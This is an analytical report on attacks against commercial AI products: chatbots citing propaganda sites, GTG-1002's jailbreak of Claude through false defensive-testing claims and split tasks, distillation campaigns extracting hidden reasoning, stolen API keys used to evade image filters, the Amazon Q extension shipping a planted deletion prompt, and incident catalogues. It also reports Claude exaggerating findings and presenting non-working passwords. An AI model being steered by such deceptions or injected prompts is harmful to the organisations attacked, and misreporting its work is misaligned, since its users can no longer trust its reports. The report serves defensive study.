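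The deeper disagreement is about why chatbots cite these sites. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They argue that if the network had influenced the models generally, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, nearly all 34 citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered.

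This is good evidence that the network has not changed the models themselves (poisoning in the strict sense), but weaker evidence that nobody manipulated the answers. A propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has had reason to cover, as Germain did with his contest. The chatbot then finds only the invented version. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* acknowledges that people may create such gaps on purpose, and NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists data voids among the weaknesses that chatbots share. The two sides agree more than their headlines suggest, but they still disagree about how often ordinary users would see such answers.

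A test in July 2026 found chatbots fairly resistant to foreign propaganda. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Some of the other answers were muddled. For example, a reply from Meta AI treated a false claim as a French magazine's reporting and included doubts about the claim only in the sixth paragraph.

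The AI summaries shown above search results did worse. Google's debunked the stories most of the time, but Bing's usually failed to. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers offered useful links. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. That addressed those questions but doesn't show how Bing would handle new false stories.

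NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Those sites may have misled Claude, or there may have been few better sources on those stories. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which NPR describes, found that inaccurate answers are associated with both citing state-aligned sites and a lack of better sources.

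### GTG-1002

People can also mislead an assistant directly by lying about who they are. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. It named the group GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

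Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, but the operators deceived it by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms doing defensive tests and by dividing the operation into small tasks that looked harmless separately. This jailbreak was an attack on Claude itself, which they also used to attack others. The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning the accounts as it found them.

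Claude sometimes misled the operators too. It exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

The most disputed claim was that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described a more modest role for Claude in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said people had built the software that directed Claude, which he called the hardest part, and had reviewed its work before each new stage. He estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. The article's opening also says Anthropic claimed the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was the number targeted, and far fewer intrusions were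 confirmed.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without these traces, other organisations couldn't check whether the same group had attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Beaumont also thought the techniques were ordinary and that existing defences could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had actually accelerated and how often people had to step in.

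The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein cited overlaps with known Chinese groups and said the hackers kept office hours, took weekends off, and paused during a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it strange that state hackers would choose an American company's closely monitored model over one of their own, unless they wanted people to notice. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking.

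These doubts are mostly about how much Claude did, and for whom. They don't affect Anthropic's claim that the operators lied about their purpose and that Claude then did the work. Anthropic gained some publicity for its model's abilities, and its report recommends AI for cyber defence, but it also had to admit that its safeguards had failed against a simple lie. The claim is therefore credible, although only Anthropic has the conversations that would prove it.

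On 1 September 2026 Anthropic published another report on misuse. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software and the groups behind it, lists 37 of the company's GTG labels under that report. The labels show that Anthropic now tracks a good deal of suspected misuse, but they don't show how many of the groups had to deceive Claude.

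## Which models and developer tools have been copied, hijacked or tampered with?

The operators of GTG-1002 used Claude to break into other organisations. According to Anthropic, several Chinese AI developers have used Claude to produce training material for their own models, which is model extraction in the broad sense. Other attackers have stolen paying customers' access to models or altered the software that programmers use to work with them.

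### How one model learns from another

Developers call this kind of copying distillation. As in the Berkeley team's imitation of commercial translators, a company trains its own model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). If x is a prompt and y₁, …, yₙ are the words of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

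The loss is small when the student gives a high probability to each word the teacher chose.

A student model learns more from answers that include the working. If the teacher model answers "What is 17 × 24?" with only "408", its answer provides one correct result, whereas adding that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68, and that the two add up to 408 demonstrates a method that works for other numbers. People copying a model therefore want its written reasoning, which Google and Anthropic usually show only as a summary.

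A teacher can also score a student's repeated attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Google sells tools for doing it. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

### Attempts to copy Gemini

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign in which someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its full reasoning. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks, and Google inferred that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google wrote that its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, but it didn't say whether any of it leaked first.

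Google did not name a culprit. It attributed such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, and said that no government-backed hacking group it tracks had directly attacked its models in 2025. Some of the researchers may have been academics, whose work would count as outside testing rather than hostile activity.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

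Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the labs had gone through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. The totals work out at roughly 700 exchanges per account, which may not look odd on its own. Anthropic said the campaigns stood out because hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times.

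To identify the labs, Anthropic compared internet addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic said it used metadata to trace activity to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It checked the timing of MiniMax's activity against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

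The 24-hour switch alone would prove little, because a reseller's ordinary customers might also move quickly to a new model. Metadata that identifies a lab's employees is much better evidence, but Anthropic published none of it. It said it had shared technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities, as it did after GTG-1002.

Anthropic also used the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. It wrote that the labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The numbers of accounts and exchanges can't establish that, because they don't measure how much each lab's model improved.

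### Larger counts and customers' data

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a bigger campaign. According to a letter described in a Reuters report carried by Euronext, operators linked to Alibaba generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five of them.

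| Lab | Period counted in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages, calculated from Anthropic's totals, give a fairer comparison than the totals because Anthropic counted DeepSeek's traffic for two weeks and Moonshot's for three months. The two Alibaba totals overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

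Some of these exchanges may not have been used as training examples. Anthropic wrote that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to tidy up reasoning it had already collected, and that Alibaba also had Claude help build its internal systems for developing models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own models' work. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the replies for training.

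If this is right, the customers were victims too. Anthropic said the forwarded requests contained names, company secrets and passwords, including live credentials for a Russian government database. The customers had chosen a Chinese service and probably didn't know an American company was receiving their data.

SenseTime bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had got them from apps and routing services that connected users to Claude. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, and Anthropic inferred that it did so to collect conversations. Anthropic can close fraudulent accounts, but it can't easily stop intermediaries from selling transcripts of legitimate users' conversations.

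Some labs also tried to get past Claude's defences. One sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. It then turned to an older Claude model and a model from another American company.

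Anthropic claimed that Alibaba had used the material to train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. Anthropic may have had an unusually good view of some labs' work, since SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. But outsiders would need the labs' records to measure how much a particular model gained.

### What others have confirmed

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of U.S. AI models. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that they dated the activity to at least late 2024 and said Beijing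 tacitly encouraged it but did not direct it.

The advisory is partly independent of Anthropic. Its list includes StepFun, which is not among the seven labs Anthropic named, and it covers the models of OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Claude. But Anthropic said in February that it was giving its technical evidence to the authorities, so the agencies' findings about Claude may be based on the same logs.

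The accusation that Moonshot copied Fable fits less well with Anthropic's account. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had used Fable to develop its new model, Kimi K3. (CyberScoop dates this to June, but Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July.) The advisory also lists Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot copied. But Anthropic's September report describes the campaigns it detected as targeting its Opus models, and says that only one distillation case involved Fable or its Mythos-class models. The attempt on Fable that it describes was Zhipu's. Kratsios cited information held by the US authorities, so the government may have had other evidence.

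The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed Kimi K3's answers statistically and found that the model identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests that Claude's writing was in its training data, but Moonshot could have collected that writing through fraudulent accounts, bought it, or picked it up from the many Claude conversations that people have posted online. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers had pointed to the lack of evidence for the US claims, and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

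The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June or September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Moonshot had issued no statement about the July accusation when The News International published *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*.

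China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lacked any actual evidence or legal basis, in a statement that the Washington research centre CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It also argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones for copying to explain them. That argument is weaker if a lab can redirect its requests to a new model within a day, as Anthropic says MiniMax did, though the lab would still need time to train its own model.

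### An attack or a breach of terms?

The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In at least one reported case, the American developer Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The comparison with Claude is imperfect because Moonshot publishes its models' parameters for others to use and Anthropic does not.

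Tian Feng, a Chinese expert, made a similar defence in the state-run Global Times (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Tian had been dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list of accused labs less than three months after the article appeared.

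Critics in the West have pointed to how Anthropic got its own training data. In 2025, the company paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the Chinese labs did what Anthropic alleges.

Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* points out that distillation, or training on another model's answers, is not in itself illegal. American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026). Google calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft and a breach of its terms of service, but says it doesn't typically threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of an AI service, the three things that computer security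 traditionally protects.

On that view, a lab that opened accounts honestly and trained on ordinary answers would have broken a contract without compromising anything. But the conduct Anthropic describes includes paying with stolen cards, which is fraud; using another company's key, which is unauthorised access; and tricking Claude into revealing hidden reasoning, which defeats a safeguard. If the reports are accurate, the campaigns are hostile incidents under this report's definition, because the labs sought commercial gain and deliberately got around controls.

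### Storm-2139 and stolen keys

A customer's software usually identifies itself to a commercial model with an API key, a long secret string sent with each request. The service treats anyone who sends the key as the customer, so a thief who finds it can use the model at the customer's expense. The traffic then appears to come from a legitimate company.

In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to make forbidden images with its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia that December. According to its complaint, the group had stolen keys from several customers and written a program called de3u, which let people generate pictures with DALL-E without writing code. The program sent their requests through the group's relay server and helped users get around the filters that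 block harmful content. Microsoft said the group also resold this access, with instructions.

Microsoft later named the group Storm-2139. In February 2025 it amended the complaint to identify four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that users had produced sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

In this case, attackers used a stolen key to compromise customers' accounts and got round the filters, misleading the system that was supposed to stop abuse. Nothing in the complaint suggests that anyone copied or altered OpenAI's models.

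The public knows the program's name and how its parts fitted together largely because Microsoft went to court to ask for an emergency order to seize a website. A company making such a request has to support it, usually in sworn statements, with specific facts that it could leave out of a blog post. Anyone can read the file once the judge unseals it. The plaintiff may also have to admit what it doesn't know, and Microsoft conceded that it could not say exactly how the group had obtained all the keys.

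The complaint gives only one side's account, which will go unchallenged if the defendant never appears in court. But it's more detailed than anything published about the copying of Claude. When Lichtenberg wrote about the first three labs in February 2026, Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against them. If it sued, it would probably have to produce some of the metadata behind its accusations.

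### The altered Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q is an AI assistant for programmers. Its extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software, had nearly a million installs by July 2025. Amazon develops the extension in a public code repository, where outsiders can propose changes but only Amazon should be able to approve them.

That month an outsider got a change into the official code without proper approval. Amazon later explained that an access token in its automated build system had more permissions than it needed. Amazon released the altered code in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. The news site 404 Media made the change public on 23 July, and Amazon told users to move to version 1.85.0. The tampered version was therefore available for at most about a week.

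The planted text was a prompt instructing the AI assistant to delete the user's files and then their resources on Amazon's cloud. This prompt injection was unusual because the instructions arrived inside the product's own software instead of in an email or on a web page. The attacker didn't need to change the model because the assistant already had tools that could delete things.

Amazon said that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer's resources were affected. The person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that he had made the code harmless on purpose, to embarrass Amazon over its security. Both explanations fit the lack of reported damage. Anyone could read the planted instructions in the public repository, so their purpose is clear, but customers had to rely mainly on Amazon's assurance that their resources were unaffected.

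The attack compromised Amazon's release process even though the deletion failed. Amazon approved the altered software and delivered it to customers through its normal channel.

### A key stolen through a supplier

In 2026 attackers also reached a large developer's model through other companies' suppliers. Anthropic's September report describes several criminals Anthropic suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. They stole one target's AI keys from its software vendors, then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

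A vendor held a copy of the key, so the target could have lost it even if its own computers were perfectly protected. The theft exposed the customer's access to an AI service, not the developer's servers or the model's parameters. Anthropic presumably recognised the activity because the key was for Claude, though it doesn't name the customer or the vendors. The same loose group of criminals also got credentials by other means. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside.

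### The cases compared

All six cases below are hostile incidents, though the Gemini campaign may not have succeeded and the Amazon Q prompt apparently didn't run.

| Company and target | Date | Grade of evidence | Source of the account | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini's reasoning | Reported February 2026 | Hostile incident (attempt) | Google Threat Intelligence Group | None known; Google named no culprit |
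| Anthropic: Claude, by three labs | Reported February 2026 | Hostile incident | Anthropic | Partial: US agencies later named all three |
| Anthropic: Claude, by seven labs | Reported September 2026 | Hostile incident | Anthropic | Partial: US agencies named five of the seven |
| Microsoft: Azure OpenAI Service | Found July 2024, public January 2025 | Hostile incident | Microsoft's court complaint | Partial: a court allowed the seizure of a website |
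| Amazon: Q extension | July 2025 | Hostile incident | Amazon and 404 Media | Strong for the planted prompt, weak for the lack of harm |
| Anthropic: a customer's AI key | Reported September 2026 | Hostile incident | Anthropic | None known |

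## Who compiles reports of such attacks, and how?

Several organisations keep public catalogues of things that have gone wrong with AI systems. MITRE's ATLAS is the one devoted to attacks. Usually, someone notices an attack or stages a test, then publishes an account or sends one to MITRE, which rewrites it in a standard form. One of the oldest records, about a site that Google owns, shows how much information can be lost in this process.

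### From a batch of odd files to a record

Around 2020, threat researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports about one family of ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Someone had submitted many samples of it in a short time to VirusTotal, Google's site for checking suspicious files with many antivirus products at once. The samples contained equivalent text and had the same compile time (when a program is built), but their code was only 74% to 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had used a program that rewrites code to make mutant copies of one working file.

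The 2020 *Case Studies Page* credits Christiaan Beek of McAfee with reporting the case. It lists his team as the source but cites no publication. MITRE's current record lists no references and dates the event only to 2020.

McAfee's researchers could see the files and the labels that antivirus products gave them. The record goes further and states that the files "poisoned the dataset the ML model(s) use" to recognise this ransomware. The "(s)" suggests that the writer didn't know how many models were affected. An antivirus product may also label a broken copy as ransomware because a fixed rule matches its text, even if no model has learned anything. The record doesn't explain the person's motive either. He may have been trying to make antivirus products unreliable, or testing whether altered copies would escape detection.

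McAfee's observation is therefore good evidence that someone submitted the files, but weak evidence that anyone's model changed. If any models did change, they belonged to the security firms that learned from the files, not to Google, which only ran the site where the files appeared.

### What an ATLAS record contains

MITRE first invited people in industry and universities to submit cases by email. The *Case Studies Page* required that the attack compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a commercial machine learning system in production. Submitters also needed permission to share the information or had to have published the research. None of these conditions required evidence that an outsider could check.

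Some entries on the list didn't follow its rules. In one, researchers recreated GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from published information while OpenAI was still holding back the full version. They never attacked an OpenAI system. In another, a researcher got into the code repository of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, because a mistake in its settings let anyone register an account. According to the entry, he used no adversarial machine learning techniques.

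Since 2024, MITRE has also developed ATLAS with companies that belong to its Center for Threat-Informed Defense. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) thanks 16 contributors, including Microsoft, the security firm CrowdStrike and several banks, but not Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic. It also describes easier ways to submit cases, a switch to monthly releases, and a first "rapid response" report, meant to speed up the analysis of major incidents.

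Each record has a title, a description and a date, and identifies the attacker and the target. Its type is either "Incident" or "Exercise". Incident records usually also name whoever reported the incident. MITRE breaks the attack into steps and links each one to a technique in its catalogue.

The record for Tay, for example, has four steps and presents the disputed poisoning as fact. The format makes the problem worse because it calls for a technique at every step but has no field for how certain it is that the step happened.

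MITRE also labels each technique as Feasible (it could work), Demonstrated (someone has shown that it works) or Realized (attackers have used it). The labels apply to techniques, not to particular companies, so attackers may not have used a given Realized technique against Google. Some Realized techniques, such as acquiring publicly available models, are harmless on their own.

The labels partly depend on which cases MITRE has recorded. For example, MITRE labels searching journals for a target's research as Feasible, but searching preprint servers for it as Demonstrated. An attacker can do either, so the labels probably differ because a recorded case mentions a preprint server.

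### Counting the cases

According to the introduction to the 2020 list, attacks "are being seen in-the-wild". Only three of the list's 11 cases were hostile: Tay, the VirusTotal files, and a scheme in which criminals fed a face recognition system prepared video instead of a live camera picture. Two of the three involved a large internet company. The entries for the camera scheme, two exercises by Microsoft and one by MITRE gave their source as "None".

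Records can improve with time. According to the current version of the camera case, which cites a Wall Street Journal article, two people in China used the method to get into a local government's tax system and fraudulently collected $77 million. But five records still have no references, including the one for VirusTotal.

ATLAS had 13 cases when its website opened and 15 a few months later, according to MITRE's *June 2021* (2021) and *October 2021* (2021) respectively. The July 2026 release has 68. Judging by the records' creation dates, MITRE added none in 2024, 23 in 2025, and 23 in the first seven months of 2026. Attacks may well have become more common, but MITRE also had more help writing them up. Cunningham and Dotter credit their project with more than 20 new cases.

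The table below sorts the 68 records by the company whose product or service MITRE names as the target. VirusTotal is listed under Google and GitHub Copilot under Microsoft.

| Target | Incidents | Exercises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft or Amazon | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| OpenAI or Anthropic, without any of those three | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Any other target | 12 | 26 | 38 |
| All records | 18 | 50 | 68 |

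Thirty records name a major company, and 24 of those are exercises. None names Meta. Two other records mention major companies only in their descriptions. One is an incident in which criminals used stolen passwords to reach models on several cloud services, including Amazon's. The other is a test involving Google's and Microsoft's catalogues of models. Some records cover several companies, such as the one on the Berkeley team's imitation of three commercial translators, so the totals count records, not attacks per company.

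The six incidents in the first two rows are Tay, VirusTotal, the altered Amazon Q extension, Storm-2139's use of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, the copying of Claude by three Chinese labs, and SesameOp. SesameOp is malware that Microsoft's incident response team found on a computer system where spies had been active for several months. The spies misused an OpenAI interface meant for building assistants to send the malware commands and receive stolen data, but they didn't mislead or alter a model.

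Without SesameOp and VirusTotal, four incidents remain in which attackers clearly targeted a major company's own AI product. In one, the Amazon Q incident, the planted prompt apparently never ran.

MITRE's two types are also broader than their names suggest. "Incident" includes the Clearview case, though the person who gained access was a researcher. It also includes failed attacks. In December 2022, researchers at the security company Norton found phishing sites whose makers had altered brand logos to fool an image model. The logos fooled the model, but other parts of the detection system caught the sites.

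"Exercise" covers outside tests, red-team exercises and laboratory demonstrations. Of the 24 exercises that name a major company, 20 are tests by outsiders on products that people use. In one, researchers at the firm Skyld took apart the Google Photos app for Android and recovered several of its models, some of which Google had not encrypted. The models were already on the phone, so the researchers didn't need to send thousands of queries to a service. In another, Microsoft's researchers found that text planted on the code-sharing site GitHub could make an Anthropic programming tool reveal a secret key. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it six days later.

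### Late and missing records

MITRE takes anywhere from a few days to more than a year to create a record. It created one for a test on OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own devices, three days after the date it gives for the test. The record about the copying of Claude took five weeks, the one for Amazon Q about six months, and the one for Storm-2139 almost a year and a half. MITRE created the EchoLeak record more than a year after the companies made EchoLeak public. Some of these delays may be shorter than they look, because the creation dates aren't always reliable. Two records listed as new in the release notes for October 2021 have a creation date of February 2022.

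ATLAS has no record of other hostile incidents, including some of the best known. As of July 2026, it had no case study on the spammers who tried to retrain Gmail's filter, the 100,000 prompts sent to Gemini, the 31 companies that planted recommendations in assistants' memories, or GTG-1002's deception of Claude. All of these had been public for at least five months, and Google's account of the Gmail attempts was eight years old.

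### Catalogues with other purposes

Other catalogues cast a wider net or look for something else. The descriptions in this table come mainly from two comparisons, one by Krawczyk and colleagues and one by Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*. (This is a different Kumar from the one who led Microsoft's 2020 survey.)

| Catalogue | What it admits | Who compiles it | What one entry covers |
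|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near-harm involving AI | The Responsible AI Collaborative, with public contributions | One incident and all the reports about it |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | The OECD | A cluster of news articles |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Its own editors, by hand | One incident or controversy |
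| AVID | Weaknesses in AI systems | The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, with outside contributors | One weakness, sometimes with several reports |
| Agent Incident Registry | Events involving AI agents, made public since 2022 | One curator and a second reviewer | One event, campaign or flaw |

The AI Incident Database is much larger than ATLAS. In March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to an MIT tracker that Krawczyk and colleagues cite. Grouping reports by incident keeps a famous case from being counted dozens of times. Each entry reliably gives a few basic facts, such as the date, the organisation that deployed the system, and who was harmed. Optional fields can record whether an attacker was involved and what he intended, but contributors fill them in inconsistently. A blank field may mean that there was no attacker or that nobody checked, so nobody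 can simply filter the database for attacks on Google.

AVID is much smaller. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 weaknesses and 10 reports on its website.

Software vulnerability records such as CVE list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak and the altered Amazon Q extension both have CVE numbers, but many weaknesses in AI products don't, partly because companies disagree with researchers about what counts as a flaw. When the security firm Lumia showed that someone with access to a person's computer could take over their sessions with Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, Microsoft replied that the attack didn't qualify for a CVE number, and Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational. MITRE nevertheless recorded the attack as an exercise.

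Such disagreements can hide real attacks. Ray is an open-source program for running large AI workloads. Its maker, Anyscale, says it left out a login check on one interface by design, and that customers should run Ray only on protected networks. The CVE entry is therefore marked as disputed, so some automated security scans don't report the problem. Researchers at the security firm Oligo found that attackers had been exploiting exposed Ray systems for at least seven months.

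### One event, several labels

Catalogues can differ in how they classify an event and whether they include it. Tay is an incident in both ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, but AVID lists it as a vulnerability. The Agent Incident Registry leaves Tay out because its coverage starts in 2022.

In January 2026 a security researcher published a harmless but deceptive add-on for OpenClaw, then called ClawdBot, to show that users would install it. Within eight hours, 16 people had run it. MITRE calls this an exercise. Kumar and colleagues classify what is almost certainly the same event as a research demonstration with real harm, because the researcher's code ran on people's machines without their consent.

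The databases also differ in how they classify research on invented software names. Chatbots sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker could publish malware under such a name. MITRE lists a test of this by researchers as an exercise that targeted ChatGPT's users. The AI Incident Database has an incident about thousands of downloads of packages with such names. The Agent Incident Registry lists a research demonstration, probably part of the same work, as real harm because companies had used the package in their own code.

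Each of these labels is correct by its own criteria. MITRE's type depends on the purpose of the people who acted, while the harm label in the Agent Incident Registry depends on what happened to others. The definition of a hostile incident is closer to MITRE's approach, so neither test would count as one. A researcher who adds up "incidents" from several catalogues may count one event twice under different names. Only four of ATLAS's 68 records refer to an entry in the AI Incident Database, so matching records between the two is mostly manual work.

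### How the Agent Incident Registry was built

Kumar and colleagues describe their method in more detail than most. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, sources, quotations, dates and titles. The curator checked every proposed match, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. The team excluded another 52 leads because it couldn't retrieve a source to support them.

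Every record needs a source that the team has retrieved and an exact quotation from it. This guards against entries supported only by a team's name, like the VirusTotal entry in ATLAS. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the source could still be wrong. One curator chose or settled the initial labels. A second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the first person's choices, so the review could catch mistakes but couldn't show whether two people working separately would have agreed. Kumar and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for AI agents.

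The registry leaves out ordinary spam filters and other systems that neither generate content nor control a physical machine. It also excludes jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text. It is therefore no help with attacks on Gmail or YouTube, but it is useful for attacks on assistants and coding tools.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
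| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that someone reported to the maker | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All records | 487 | 184 |

Overall, 184 of the 487 records, or 38%, involve real harm. But this percentage depends heavily on how much researchers publish. Suppose they had published twice as many flaws and demonstrations, with the same small share causing harm. The last two rows would then add up to 570 records, 10 of them harmful, and the overall share would be

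(92 + 87 + 10) / (110 + 92 + 570) = 189/772 ≈ 24%.

The share would have fallen by more than a third although attackers had done exactly as much damage as before.

A single prolific source can noticeably change the figures. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the harmful or risky action, 24% involve real harm. Excluding the records that originated with Embrace the Red, a security research blog, raises that share to 31%. The same blog is responsible for five of ATLAS's 50 exercises, so catalogues that seem to confirm each other may be drawing on the same few researchers.

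Kumar and colleagues conclude that their records can't be used to estimate how often agents fail or to rank companies, because companies that handle reports openly become more visible and defences that work rarely make the news. Kumar and colleagues compare their approach to NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation problems. NASA also merges several reports of one event and warns against using them to estimate how often such events occur.

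### What studies add to the catalogues, and what they lose

Researchers have also looked for gaps in these catalogues. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists 93 threats, with 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. It reports several that ATLAS didn't cover, including the theft of language models through commercial interfaces. MITRE has since added the copying of Claude, so that gap was real. But more than half of the 93 threats came from research papers, and some that are missing from ATLAS may never have been used outside a laboratory.

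Foundjem and colleagues describe the 26 cases from ATLAS as "real-world incidents", but at least eight must have been exercises, because even in July 2026 MITRE classed only 18 of its records as incidents. The paper also wrongly lists GPT-2 as a convolutional neural network, a design used mainly for images. The researchers used ChatGPT to extract much of the information from over 300 articles, which may explain some errors.

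Krawczyk and colleagues repeat another study's larger count of 500 adversarial attacks in something called the "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset". These can't be 500 cases documented in ATLAS, which had only 68 several months later. Readers who see the figure next to MITRE's name could easily mistake it for a count of real attacks.

### Hugging Face

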